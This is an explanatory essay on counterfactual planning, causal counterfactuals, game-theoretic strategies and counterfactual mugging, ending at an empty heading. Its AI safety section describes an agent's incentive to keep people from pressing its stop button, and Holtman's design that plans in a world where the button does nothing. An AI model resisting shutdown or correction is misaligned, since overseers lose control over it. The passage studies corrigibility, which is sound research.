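# Counterfactual planning: how an AI system plans for situations that are not real, and what that means for safety

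## What it means to plan for a situation that is not real

Counterfactual planning means working out what would achieve a given goal in a described situation, which may or may not be the real one. Hospital managers do this when they plan how they would run the wards without mains power, and a chess player does it when she works out her reply to a move her opponent will probably never make. Computer programs do it too. Researchers in AI safety became interested because a system that only works out what would succeed in an imagined situation seems at first quite different from a system that acts.

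The term "counterfactual planning" covers two designs that are easily confused. Both search for a good plan in an altered model of the world. The first returns the plan and takes no action. The second uses the plan to choose an action, then performs that action in the real world.

### The parts of a planner

A planner is a system that takes a situation and a goal, searches over courses of action, and returns one that scores well. Suppose some medicine must cross a river. A van can take it over a bridge, which works 95% of the time when the bridge is open. The medicine can also go by ferry, or by a long road that crosses the river much further up, but both options are worse than taking the bridge when it is open.

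The situation is the information the planner has about today: where the van is, what time it is, and that the bridge is open. The goal is to get the medicine across, expressed as a score, such as 1 if the medicine arrives and 0 if it does not. The world model represents how situations change in response to actions. Here it gives a van on an open bridge a 0.95 probability of arriving, and it gives lower probabilities for the ferry and the road. The search uses the model to compute each available plan's expected score, which is the average score with every outcome weighted by its probability. (With a score of 1 or 0, this is the probability of arrival.) The output is the plan with the highest expected score or, in problems too large to search completely, the best plan found. Today the output is "take the bridge".

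The bridge is open today, and someone asks the planner what to do if it were closed. Write $M$ for the world model, $h$ for the hypothesis that the bridge is closed, and $M_h$ for the model once $h$ has altered it. With $A$ as the set of available plans and $U$ as the score, the task is to find

$$a^{*}_{h} = \arg\max_{a \in A}\ \mathbb{E}_{M_h}\left[\,U \mid a\,\right],$$

the plan $a$ with the highest expected score in the altered model. The everyday task is the same expression with $M$ in place of $M_h$. The goal, the list of plans and the search all stay as they were. In $M_h$ the bridge plan scores 0, so the answer is the ferry or the road, whichever has the better chance. Nothing in the expression depends on whether $h$ is true.

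In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), Koen Holtman uses a dice game to show how to alter a model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means hypothetical systems that match or exceed people at general problem solving.) A player throws a green die and a red die and adds the numbers. The model has a variable for each die, a variable for the score, and a rule for each variable. To create a counterfactual world, Holtman leaves the original model unchanged and alters one rule in a copy, so that the red die has a six on every face. This raises the average score from 7 to 9.5. If the green die lands the same way in both worlds, the counterfactual score is higher five times out of six, and the scores are equal when the ordinary red die lands on six.

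If we close the bridge by copying $M$ and changing only that entry, the remaining facts may no longer fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Counterfactuals* gives the example of a match that nobody has struck in a dark room, where a struck match and a dark room never go together. The darkness and the rule are each consistent with the supposition that someone struck the match, but not both at once. Similarly, if a traffic website lists the bridge as open, and lists it as open only when it is, anyone who supposes the bridge closed has to give up one of those facts. The supposition also doesn't specify why the bridge is closed, and a flood that closed it might stop the ferry too. So a short hypothesis does not by itself determine $M_h$, and different ways of supposing the same thing can give different numbers and a different best plan.

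### Supposing, believing, preparing and acting as if

If the ferry is better than the road in $M_h$, the model where the bridge is closed, the planner answers "ferry". The van still goes over the bridge, because $M$, the model of the real situation, has not changed and nobody asked for a change of route.

Believing that the bridge is closed is different from planning for a closed bridge. Here, a planner believes something when its own world model $M$ contains it. If $M$ contains the closure, the planner mistakenly sends today's medicine by ferry. A photograph of cars crossing the bridge would be a reason to revise $M$, since, as Holtman points out, an observation can falsify a model that serves as a theory of the world. The photograph doesn't count against $M_h$, because $M_h$ isn't meant to describe today.

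Preparing is different again, because it means giving something up now for a closure that may not happen. In the planner's model, the bridge is open but has probability $p$ of closing before the van gets there. Reserving a place on the ferry lowers the score by $c$ whether or not the bridge closes, and adds $g$ to the expected score if it does. The reservation is worthwhile when $p \times g > c$. If $c$ is 0.01 and $g$ is 0.3, it is worthwhile once the chance of closure exceeds about 3%. Supposing involves no such calculation, because the answer to "what if it were closed?" is the same whether closures happen every week or once in a century. Preparing does draw on supposing, though, since estimating $g$ requires some idea of what one would do at a closed bridge.

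A planner can also act as if the bridge were closed. Here $M$ correctly represents the bridge as open, but the planner chooses its plan in $M_h$ and the van carries it out. The medicine goes by ferry today, which lowers the chance of success from 0.95 to the ferry's real chance. This can be sensible if, for example, a dispatcher wants to rehearse the ferry route or the police have asked drivers to keep the bridge clear. An onlooker could not tell from this one delivery whether the planner believes the bridge is closed or is only acting as if it were, since the van does the same thing in both cases. But a planner that is only acting as if the bridge were closed still has a model in which the bridge is open, so it can go back to using the bridge tomorrow without learning anything new.

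| | What the planner's own model holds | Does the answer depend on how likely a closure is? | Today's medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believing | The bridge is closed | Yes; the model treats closure as a fact | Goes by ferry |
| Supposing | The bridge is open; a separate copy has it closed | No | Goes by bridge |
| Preparing | The bridge is open and may close | Yes | Goes by bridge, with a ferry place in reserve |
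| Acting as if | The bridge is open; a separate copy has it closed | No | Goes by ferry |

### The subjunctive plan

Supposing produces a subjunctive plan, which is a plan of the form "if situation S held, doing this would achieve goal G". In the example, the plan is that if the bridge were closed, sending the medicine by ferry would get it across. "Subjunctive plan" is not a settled term, and this is a working definition. A hypothetical planner is a system that only outputs subjunctive plans and does not carry them out.

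A subjunctive plan makes a claim about a situation S, whether or not S holds. A plan to use the ferry if the bridge were closed is not a recommendation to use the ferry today, and a dispatcher can accept the plan without deciding to use the ferry even on the day the bridge closes. Philosophers often mean something different by a plan. For Allan Gibbard, a plan is a state of mind that settles what to do, in expected or merely hypothetical circumstances. On his account, to judge that a thirsty man ought to drink is to plan to drink if one were in his situation.

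"Subjunctive" is more accurate than "counterfactual" here, because "counterfactual" suggests that the supposition is false, which it need not be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, linguists use "indicative" for clauses that a speaker commits to and "subjunctive" for clauses that leave the matter open. The encyclopedia gives this example: if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly the symptoms he is showing now. A doctor could use that sentence to argue that Jones did take arsenic. Similarly, the bridge may have closed ten minutes ago without anyone telling the planner, and the ferry plan would have the same content.

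Grammatical mood can also change what a supposition implies. The Stanford Encyclopedia's notes give an example from the philosopher Ernest Adams, who in 1970 compared "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, Kennedy would be alive today" with the indicative version, in which Kennedy is alive today if Oswald didn't shoot him. Adams held that only the first is justified. We know Kennedy is dead, so if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. Similarly, if the bridge *is* closed, the traffic website is wrong, but if the bridge *were* closed, the website would list it as closed. Someone who types "bridge closed" into a planner may mean either.

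Alan Hájek's work on conditionals bears on how much a subjunctive plan claims. He argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false because their outcomes depend on chance. The ferry might break down, so it is not strictly true that the medicine *would* arrive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's notes, he allows exceptions where the consequent includes a probability. A planner that computes expected scores already has that probability, so "would achieve G" is best read as "would achieve G with probability q". I think Hájek's argument loses most of its force against a plan stated this way.

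The other result is that a conditional of this kind can hold for one supposition and fail when more detail is added. If the bridge were closed, taking the ferry would probably work, but it would not if the ferry crew were also on strike. A subjunctive plan for S is therefore not guaranteed to work for S plus further facts, and any real bridge closure will involve further facts.

### How the phrase appears in print

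"Counterfactual planning" has no standard definition. Holtman notes that machine-learning researchers had already used counterfactual planning to improve their systems' performance, for purposes unrelated to safety. Two of the applications were poker and online advertising. Researchers working on planning with incomplete information gave the name "hypothetical planning" to a method that alternates between planning and taking actions to gather missing facts.

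More recent work uses counterfactuals to explain plans. *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (2025) defines a counterfactual scenario as a planning problem produced from the original one by a minimal sequence of permitted changes. A user might ask why the van did not take the ferry. In the "existential" version, the user looks for the nearest problem in which at least one valid plan uses the ferry. If any plan that gets the medicine across counts as valid, that is the original problem with no changes, an outcome the paper allows, because the ferry was available even though the chosen plan did not use it. In the "universal" version, every valid plan must use the ferry, so the user would have to close both the bridge and the long road. The unreal situation is the output of this search, whereas a hypothetical planner receives it as an input.

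*Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) varies the actions and keeps the starting situation fixed. In one example, an agent picks up an object and drops it, and then knows that it is broken. The counterfactual explanation is the closest alternative sequence of actions after which the agent knows that the object is not broken: picking it up, dropping it, and repairing it.

### Two senses in AI safety

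In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo debated in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a prominent pessimist about controlling advanced AI. Ngo described a system that takes a situation and a goal and outputs a plan for getting from one to the other. He then imagined giving it "a situation that we're not actually in". The system, which the two men called a hypothetical planner, returns a plan that would work in that situation and does nothing else. In the terms used above, it supposes, and its output is a subjunctive plan.

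Holtman's counterfactual planning agents, described in January of the same year, find the best action in a deliberately altered world model and then perform that action in the real world. Holtman calls the modelled world where the agent chooses its action the "planning world", and the world it acts in and learns from the "learning world". If the bridge were closed in the planning world, such an agent would put today's medicine on the ferry, even if the real bridge were open.

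The altered model also serves a different purpose in each design. Ngo's planner receives a new hypothesis with each request, and its answer is useful only if its model of the supposed situation is accurate. In Holtman's design, an engineer builds a mismatch with reality into the agent's model to change what the agent does.

Safety researchers took up the two ideas for different reasons. Ngo hoped that people could get very capable systems to do hard intellectual work, including AI safety research, before those systems became inclined to seek power. Yudkowsky doubted that the skill could be separated from the danger so easily. Ngo offered the hypothetical planner as a case where it might be, because it reasons about how to reach goals without choosing its own outputs as a means to one. Holtman started from the problem that any goal people write for a powerful agent will probably be somewhat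 wrong, so they need to be able to stop the agent and correct it. But an agent that plans accurately may find that being stopped would lower its score, which gives it a reason to keep people from pressing its stop button. Holtman's remedy is to have the agent plan in a world where pressing the button has no effect on its ability to act. The button in the real world still works, and the agent's planning gives it no direct reason to keep people from pressing it.

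## How a hypothesis is put into the planner's model

Someone has to turn "suppose the bridge were closed" into an altered model $M_h$, whether the system only plans or also acts. How they do this can change the recommended plan, as the river crossing example shows once the model includes the weather.

Storms occur on one day in ten. The bridge closes with probability 0.9 in a storm and 0.01 in calm weather. The ferry gets the medicine across with probability 0.1 in a storm and 0.9 in calm weather, and the road does so with probability 0.6 in a storm and 0.7 in calm weather. The weather affects all three routes, but closing the bridge does not affect the ferry or the road. With the bridge closed, the ferry is better on a calm day and the road is better on a stormy one. The two are equally good when the probability of a storm is 2/7 (about 29%), so the choice between them depends on the probability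 of a storm in $M_h$.

### Conditioning, intervention and Pearl's counterfactual

Conditioning means supposing that someone has observed the closure, and revising beliefs about its causes to match. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a storm:

$$P(\text{storm}\mid\text{closed}) = \frac{P(\text{closed}\mid\text{storm})\,P(\text{storm})}{P(\text{closed})} = \frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1 + 0.01\times 0.9} = \frac{10}{11}.$$

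The bridge rarely closes in calm weather, so a closed bridge is strong evidence of a storm. The ferry's expected score is $\frac{10}{11}\times 0.1+\frac{1}{11}\times 0.9$, about 0.17, and the road's is about 0.61, so the planner recommends the road.

Intervention means supposing that something outside the model has set the fact. Perhaps the police close the bridge for a parade. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as $do(\text{closed})$, and von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, set out his definition as an operation on equations. Each variable in the model has an equation that computes its value from its causes. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave all the others alone. Once the bridge's equation is just "closed", the weather no longer appears in it, and the closure is no longer evidence about the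 weather:

$$P(\text{storm}\mid do(\text{closed})) = P(\text{storm}) = 0.1.$$

Now the ferry scores $0.1\times 0.1+0.9\times 0.9=0.82$ and the road scores 0.69, so the planner recommends the ferry.

Pearl's counterfactual also takes in what the planner knows about today. His models have background variables for whatever the equations leave unexplained, which here means the weather and the luck that decides whether a particular storm closes the bridge. The calculation has three steps:

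1. Abduction: infer the background variables from the evidence.
2. Action: replace the equation for the supposed variable with a constant.
3. Prediction: compute the outcome from the altered equations and the inferred background.

In symbols, the probability that $Y$ would have been $y$ if $X$ had been $x$, given evidence $z$, is

$$P(Y_x=y\mid z)=\sum_u P(u\mid z)\,\mathbf{1}\{Y_x(u)=y\}.$$

Here $u$ is one setting of the background variables, and $Y_x(u)$ is the value $Y$ takes under that setting when $X$ is fixed at $x$. The last factor is 1 if that value is $y$ and 0 otherwise.

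Suppose the planner knows that today is stormy and the bridge is open. In the abduction step, it sets the chance of a storm to 100%. In the action step, it closes the bridge in its model. The prediction step then gives 0.1 for the ferry and 0.6 for the road, so the planner chooses the road. If the planner knows only that the bridge is open, abduction lowers the chance of a storm from 10% to about 1%, because storms usually close the bridge, and the planner chooses the ferry.

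| Reading | What the planner knows about today | Chance of a storm in $M_h$ | Ferry | Road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Nothing | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Intervention | Nothing | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Pearl's counterfactual | Storm, bridge open | 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Pearl's counterfactual | Bridge open | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The right reading depends on what the plan is for. A dispatcher who wants written instructions for the next closure should condition, because ten out of eleven closures coincide with a storm, and instructions to use the ferry would fail about 83% of the time. If she plans to close the bridge herself on a day chosen without looking at the forecast, intervention gives the right numbers. The counterfactual suits a review of today, such as estimating what effect a closure this morning would have had.

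Conditioning also fails when the planner knows that the hypothesis is false. Once the evidence includes "the bridge is open", the probability of "closed" is zero and Bayes' rule divides by zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019), Ernest Adams proposed using the probabilities a person held before learning that the supposition was false. But if someone declines to bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, it seems right to tell him that he would have won if he had bet, while Adams's proposal gives him only a one-half chance of winning. Dorothy Edgington's solution is to add facts learned later, provided they are causally independent of the supposition. The coin's landing heads can be added if betting has no influence on it. This solution works, but it needs causal information, which Pearl's models contain and a table of probabilities does not.

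### Editing the diagram

Holtman uses diagrams instead of the *do* notation, which he considers poorly suited to the complicated counterfactual worlds he wants to define. The factual model is a diagram $f$, with a node for each variable, its rule written above it, and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The altered copy, $c$, models a second world with its own variables. In the dice game, $S_f$ is the score with the ordinary red die and $S_c$ is the score with the one that shows 6 on every side. Holtman can therefore write $P(S_c>S_f)=5/6$, and it is clear which world each score belongs to. A program can also run either diagram as a simulator, following the arrows and filling in a value at each node, much as a spreadsheet does.

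Holtman regards this as the same mathematics as Pearl's at a deeper level. Writing the constant "closed" above the bridge node is an intervention. Also fixing the weather node at "storm" reproduces the counterfactual for a stormy day, and changing the chance of a storm to 10/11 instead reproduces the conditioning numbers. The notation doesn't determine which reading is correct, but whoever makes the edit has to specify one. Edits can change rules as well as facts, such as by making a ferry sail in any weather or, in Holtman's safety designs, making a stop button do nothing.

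To compare the two worlds, we also have to decide whether they share the throw of the green die. The altered game scores higher 5/6 of the time if they do, but only about 74% of the time if each world has its own throw. In Pearl's counterfactual, the worlds share the throw because the background variables carry over from the factual world. A planner that only needs the best plan inside $M_h$ can skip this decision, but anyone asking how much better or worse today would have gone has to make it.

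### Which facts to hold fixed

Philosophers were already arguing over the same choice before Pearl's models existed. Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, began with a procedure adapted from Frank Ramsey, in which you add the supposition to your beliefs, adjust the others until everything is consistent, and see whether the conclusion follows. He turned this into a truth condition by saying that "If A, then B" is true when B holds in the possible world where A is true and everything else differs as little as possible from the actual world. He acknowledged that there is usually more than one way to make the adjustments and left the choice to context.

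David Lewis developed a similar theory in which several worlds can tie for nearest and B has to hold in all of them. At first he measured nearness by overall resemblance. Kit Fine objected that if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a holocaust. Yet a world where he presses it and the mechanism jams is much more like ours than a devastated world is. A planner built on overall resemblance would make the same mistake. If the medicine really arrived today, the closed-bridge world most like today may be one where it also arrived, so a hopeless ferry crossing would appear to succeed.

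Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied by ranking what makes a possible world close to ours. The most important criterion is avoiding large violations of the laws of nature, followed by matching our history exactly for as long as possible, and then avoiding small violations. Approximate resemblance after the two histories diverge counts for little or nothing. The nearest world where Nixon presses the button therefore matches ours until shortly beforehand, diverges through one "small miracle", and then leads to the holocaust. Jamming the mechanism would require a second miracle and gain only approximate resemblance. Under the same ranking, if the day is calm and the bridge is open, the nearest world where the bridge is closed differs by some small departure that closes it. The weather there is still calm, so the ferry is the better choice.

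The coin bet is a counterexample to the ranking too, since people hold fixed how the coin lands even though it lands after the decision to bet. G. Lee Bowie objected that weights chosen to match our verdicts can't explain those verdicts. Lewis wanted his analysis to make the past independent of the present. In *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, Elga uses the physics of irreversible processes to argue that it fails to do this in many ordinary cases.

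A designer can avoid this problem more easily than a philosopher, because she can stipulate that the past stays fixed. Lewis considered a similar rule, which keeps actual history up to a short transition period, makes the supposition true with as little change as possible, and then lets events follow the laws of nature. The transition is necessary because a match lying a foot from the striking surface can't be struck without first moving. He rejected the rule as a general theory because it doesn't cover suppositions without a date, such as kangaroos having no tails, and because it rules out time travel by definition. Neither limitation seems serious for a system that plans deliveries.

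Pearl replaced miracles with changes to particular equations. Eric Hiddleston objects to this method with the example of a cannon that produces a flash and a bang at the same moment whenever someone lights it. Nobody has lit it, but it seems true that if there had been a flash, there would have been a bang. In Pearl's method, however, an intervention on the flash cuts its connection to the lighting of the cannon, so the cannon stays unlit and there is no bang. The usual reply, which von Kügelgen and colleagues take from the philosopher James Woodward, is that there are two kinds of counterfactual with different uses. Pearl's kind is for working out whether producing a flash by other means would cause a bang, and the other is for working out what a flash would have indicated. I find this convincing for the cannon, though it means Pearl's method doesn't cover everything people mean by "if".

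The other kind is the backtracking reading, in which the laws stay fixed and the past can differ. Lewis illustrates it with Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse, because he is still angry. But Jim is proud and would never ask after such a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis accepted that this backtracking reasoning can be correct in some contexts, but he thought people soon return to holding the past fixed. Von Kügelgen and colleagues report a later finding by Gerstenberg and colleagues that people backtrack more when asked about the causes of a supposed event, and that most don't when asked about its effects.

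To make backtracking precise, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a rule $P_B(u^*\mid u)$ for how likely each alternative background $u^*$ is, given the actual background $u$. They work through a model with three equations, $X=U_X$, $Y=X+U_Y$ and $Z=X+Y+U_Z$, whose background variables are independent and have mean 0 and variance 1. In the actual case $X=1$, $Y=2$ and $Z=2$, and we suppose that $Y$ had been 3 instead. Conditioning on $Y=3$ alone gives $Z$ an average of 4.5, since a high $Y$ suggests a high $X$. Setting $Y$ to 3 by intervention gives $Z$ an average of 3, with considerable spread. In Pearl's counterfactual, the actual values determine every background variable, so $Z$ is exactly 3. Under backtracking, a change in $U_X$ or $U_Y$ must account for the extra unit of $Y$. If the whole change is in $U_Y$, then $Z$ is 3. If it is in $U_X$, then $Z$ is 4, because $X$ also feeds into $Z$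 directly. Splitting the change evenly gives 3.5.

The same thing can reverse the advice about the medicine. On a calm day with the bridge open, Pearl's counterfactual keeps the weather calm, so the ferry is better, 0.9 to 0.7. Suppose instead that each background fact has the same small chance of being drawn afresh and otherwise keeps today's value. The bridge can then be closed in two main ways without breaking any law. A fresh draw of the weather can bring a storm that closes the bridge, with probability about $0.1\times0.9$, or a fresh draw of luck can produce the 1-in-100 closure in calm weather. The storm is about nine times as likely, so the road is better, by about 0.61 to 0.18.

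The main objection to backtracking is that its answers depend on the choice of $P_B$. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that full backtracking may change facts that have nothing to do with how the supposition comes about. Defenders can reply that every account needs some measure of closeness, and that writing the measure as a formula at least lets others criticize the choice. According to *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), one can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by choosing which variables to hold fixed, which suggests that the two sides disagree more about what to hold fixed than about method.

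If the laws are deterministic, though, the standard accounts have an awkward consequence. If today had been different, either a law would have failed or the past would have been different all the way back. *Counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* proposes a semantics meant to avoid having to choose between these. The same choice causes trouble for causal decision theory, the view that an agent should judge its options by what each would bring about.

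### Hypotheses far from the data

The probabilities have been given so far, but a trained system has to learn them. In Holtman's formal treatment, the learned model only has to approximate the real world well enough for the application, for instance by reaching a minimum benchmark score. A model can meet that standard and still be badly wrong about situations the benchmark rarely includes.

The bridge closes in calm weather on 0.9% of days, so there is about a 40% chance that 100 days of records contain no such closure. A planner that learns raw frequencies from records without one will conclude that only storms close the bridge, and it cannot calculate a result if it conditions on a closure in calm weather. An intervention still produces an answer, which is 0.9 for the ferry in calm weather, but that figure comes entirely from days when the bridge was open. It assumes that the ferry runs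 equally well when the bridge is closed, and the records contain no calm day that could confirm this. If drivers turned back from the bridge fill up the ferry, the figure is wrong, but the planner still returns its plan with the same apparent precision.

More records of the same kind don't always help. Suppose the records leave out the weather and show that the ferry succeeds on 17% of the days when the bridge is closed and 89% of the days when it is open. These records fit a model in which storms disrupt both the bridge and the ferry, but they also fit one in which the closure itself ruins the ferry service. If the police close the bridge for a parade, the ferry's chance of success is 0.82 under the storm model and 0.17 under the other. The road's is 0.69, so the better choice depends on which model is right. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a bare version of the problem, in which "X causes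 Y", "Y causes X" and "something else causes both" all produce identical observations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* treats the evidence as determining only which causal models are consistent with it, even on the generous assumption that the true probabilities are available. Records from a few days on which someone closed the bridge in good weather would help to tell the two models apart.

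Searching for the best plan makes these errors worse. Suppose a hundred untried routes each have a true success probability of 0.5, and the model's estimates are off by up to 0.2 either way. The search picks the highest estimate, so it will probably return a route rated close to 0.7. The further a hypothesis takes the planner from its data, the more of its options have unreliable estimates like these. In a system that also acts, a plan that looks best because of such an error can do real damage, and Holtman lists this among the ways his safety designs can fail.

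A hypothesis can also contradict the model's rules. Suppose the traffic website always matches the state of the bridge, and someone asks what to do if the bridge were closed while the website listed it as open. Conditioning fails because this combination has probability zero, and conditioning on it would mean dividing by zero. Backtracking has no solution either, because every possible background makes the website and the bridge agree. Intervening on both variables gives an answer by breaking the rule that connects them, but that answer describes a world with a faulty website, which may not be what the person meant. One compromise, which von Kügelgen and colleagues credit to Tyrus Fisher, is to backtrack where a solution exists and otherwise to make as few interventions as possible.

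Some suppositions are about the rules themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a light controlled by two switches, and the supposition that only one of them had controlled it. Pearl's method sets variables to constants, so it can't express this supposition, but an edit to the rule above the light's node in one of Holtman's diagrams can. No edit can make a contradiction true. For impossible suppositions, Stalnaker provided an "absurd world" in which every statement is true, including contradictions. A planner has no reason to choose one plan over another in that world, because every plan succeeds and so does its opposite.

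## Choosing in advance for inputs that may never arrive

In the cases so far, someone had to give the planner each hypothesis. A policy already includes its hypotheses, because it assigns an action to every input the system could receive. For example, a dispatcher's policy might be to use the bridge when the website lists it as open and the road when it doesn't. On a day when the website lists the bridge as open, the second half of that policy is a subjunctive plan for a situation that isn't real.

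Some instructions in a policy go unused by chance. Others can never apply, because the policy's own choices rule out the situations they cover. For example, if the dispatcher always sends the van by road, the driver will never use an instruction about long queues at the ferry. Game theorists found that leaving such an instruction out, or filling it in at random, can still matter a great deal.

### Instructions that a strategy never uses

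In game theory, a strategy is a player's policy for a whole game. Pacuit and Roy's lecture slides on reasoning in games describe a game with at most three moves. Ann can stop at once or pass to Bob. Bob can then stop or pass back to Ann. If he passes, Ann can stop or pass one last time, and either choice ends the game.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 2 | 1 |
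| Bob stops | 1 | 6 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 7 | 5 |
| Ann passes at her second move | 6 | 6 |

The usual way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts from the last move. At her second move Ann would stop, since stopping gives her 7 and passing gives her 6. Bob would therefore get 5 by passing and 6 by stopping, so he would stop. That would leave Ann with 1, so she stops on her first move and takes 2.

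Ann's strategy is "stop, and stop again at the second move", although there is no second move after the first stop. If her instruction for the second move were "pass" instead, and Bob knew it, he would get 6 whether he stopped or passed, so he would have no reason to stop. If he then passed, Ann would get 6 instead of 2.

An unused instruction can also work as a threat. Suppose a second ferry company is thinking of opening on a river, and the existing company's strategy is to start a ruinous price war if it does. If the newcomer stays away, each company's strategy is a best reply to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium, and the existing company never has to carry out its threat. But if the newcomer did open, the existing company would do better to share the trade. Reinhard Selten introduced "perfect" equilibrium in 1965 to exclude equilibria that rely on threats like this one. In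 *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he called his earlier use of the word premature, renamed the old concept "subgame perfect" and proposed a stricter one.

The stricter concept assumes that every player has a tiny chance of making a mistake, which game theorists call a tremble, so play has some chance of reaching every point in the tree. An unused instruction then becomes a plan for what to do after a mistake. Theorists disagree about whose mistakes should count. Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, discuss a variant in which each player allows for other players' mistakes but ignores her own future ones. They find it odd that such a player would risk a later mistake when she could secure her best result immediately.

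Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal, so it shouldn't be read as only a plan of action. Ann doesn't need a plan for a move she will never make, but Bob's expectation about that move is part of why stopping at once is best for her. I think this reading fits the example better than trembles do, because Ann's reasoning makes sense even if nobody slips.

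Robert Stalnaker, whose theory of conditionals uses the nearest possible world, took the instructions to be counterfactuals and asked what would make them true. Robert Aumann had proved that players will follow backward induction if their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each is rational, knows that the others are, knows that they know it, and so on. Stalnaker built a model in which rationality is common knowledge but the players don't follow backward induction. Halpern, in *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, showed that both results are correct, because the two men interpret "if the player were to reach this point, he would be rational there" differently. Aumann judges Bob's choice by what Bob actually knows. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that Stalnaker judges it in another possible state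 of the world, which a selection function picks for that point in the tree and in which Bob's beliefs may be different.

They could well be. If Bob has to move, Ann has done something that backward induction rules out. Pacuit and Roy point out that either she had doubts about how Bob reasons or she made a mistake, and in both cases rationality is no longer common knowledge. Bob might then expect a second mistake, and pass. The philosophers disagreed about the same question in the closed bridge example, which was what facts still hold under the supposition. In *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* (1996), Stalnaker argues that nobody can avoid this question, because deliberating about what to do already means reasoning about situations that the agent knows will never happen.

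Bonanno (2021), in *Rational play in games*, would rather drop the unused instructions. He uses an example from Fudenberg and Levine in which two players each have a chance to hand the game to a third. The first declines because she expects the third player to go left, and the second declines because he expects him to go right. One of them must be wrong, but neither will find out, and Bonanno sees no need to settle which. In another of his examples, two respectable methods of analysis both predict that the first player will end the game immediately, but they give different answers about what the second player would have done otherwise. Bonanno's models record only the actual moves and the beliefs of the players who make them. This is enough to predict play, but it doesn't help someone who has to write a complete policy and has reason to think that others will read it.

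### Choosing before seeing the input

The difficulty may remain even when there is only one chooser. Stalnaker quotes Fudenberg and Tirole as saying that events of probability zero are irrelevant in individual decisions but important in games, and he replies that the contrast is an accident of how people formulate the two theories. A decision that involves a good predictor supports his view.

The ordinary way to decide is to look at the input $x$, revise one's beliefs, and take the action with the highest expected score given $x$. Updateless choice reverses the order. The agent uses the beliefs it had before any input to pick the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected score,

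$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[\,U\mid\pi\,],$$

and then, when $x$ arrives, does whatever $\pi^{*}$ prescribes for $x$. Wei Dai proposed a decision theory of this kind in 2009. Usually the order makes no difference. If the score after each input depends only on the action taken there, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,U\mid\pi\,]=\sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\,U\mid x,\pi(x)\,],$$

and the best policy simply contains the best action for every input that has some chance of arriving. The two methods come apart when the score after one input depends on what the policy would have done after another.

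Vladimir Nesov constructed such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict what you would do, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for \$100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you \$10,000, but only if you would have paid the \$100 on tails. You learn of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

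Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

$$\tfrac12\times(-100)+\tfrac12\times 10{,}000=4{,}950$$

dollars and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs \$100 and brings in nothing. The advantage in advance doesn't depend on a perfect predictor. If Omega is right with probability $q$ about what you would do, paying is worth $5{,}000q-50$ and refusing is worth $5{,}000(1-q)$, so paying is the better policy once $q$ exceeds 50.5%.

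Nesov rules out the easy reasons for handing over the money. The deal happens once, so you can't be building a reputation. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that no other version of you collects in a parallel branch of the universe. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* describes what an agent would do under each of the main decision theories. Under causal decision theory, the agent refuses because paying now brings about no benefit. Under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good the news of it would be, the agent also refuses because it already knows how the coin fell. Under updateless decision theory, the agent pays.

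One argument for paying starts from commitment. Anyone who learned of the game beforehand would gladly sign a contract that fined her \$1,000 for refusing, and it seems strange that a rational person should need the contract. One commenter on Nesov's post observed that if you want to be the sort of person who does something when a situation arises, you had better do it when the situation arises. In a symmetric version of the game, Omega asks for \$100 however the coin lands, then pays \$10,000 to anyone who would also have paid had it landed the other way. People who pay always leave with \$9,900 in the actual world, rather than only in a counterfactual one, while those who refuse get nothing.

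The case against paying is that the person holding the \$100 knows the coin fell tails. The expected gain of \$4,950 gave half its weight to heads, which she now knows did not happen, and giving weight to such events is normally a mistake. Even if it was good to have a disposition to pay, it may not be good to act on it now. The problem is clearer in another commenter's version, where Omega asks for fifteen murders instead of the \$100, and heads would have brought something enormous in return. Some replied that they would commit the murders. Others said that a person in that position should sooner conclude that she had gone mad, which is sensible but leaves open what she should do if she is sane.

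Another objection is that whether an updateless agent should pay depends on its prior beliefs. A commenter invented "No-mega", who gives \$10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is $p$, paying is the better policy when $4{,}950(1-p)>10{,}000p$, so when $p$ is below about 33%. Defenders of paying answer that Nesov's problem includes Omega and not No-mega. But the agent learned this in the same conversation in which it learned how the coin landed. An updateless agent needs either a principled reason to take account of the first fact and ignore the second, or a prior that covers every predictor it might have met. I think the symmetric version is good evidence that refusing is sometimes a mistake, but it doesn't show which prior to use.

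### Suppositions about one's own choice

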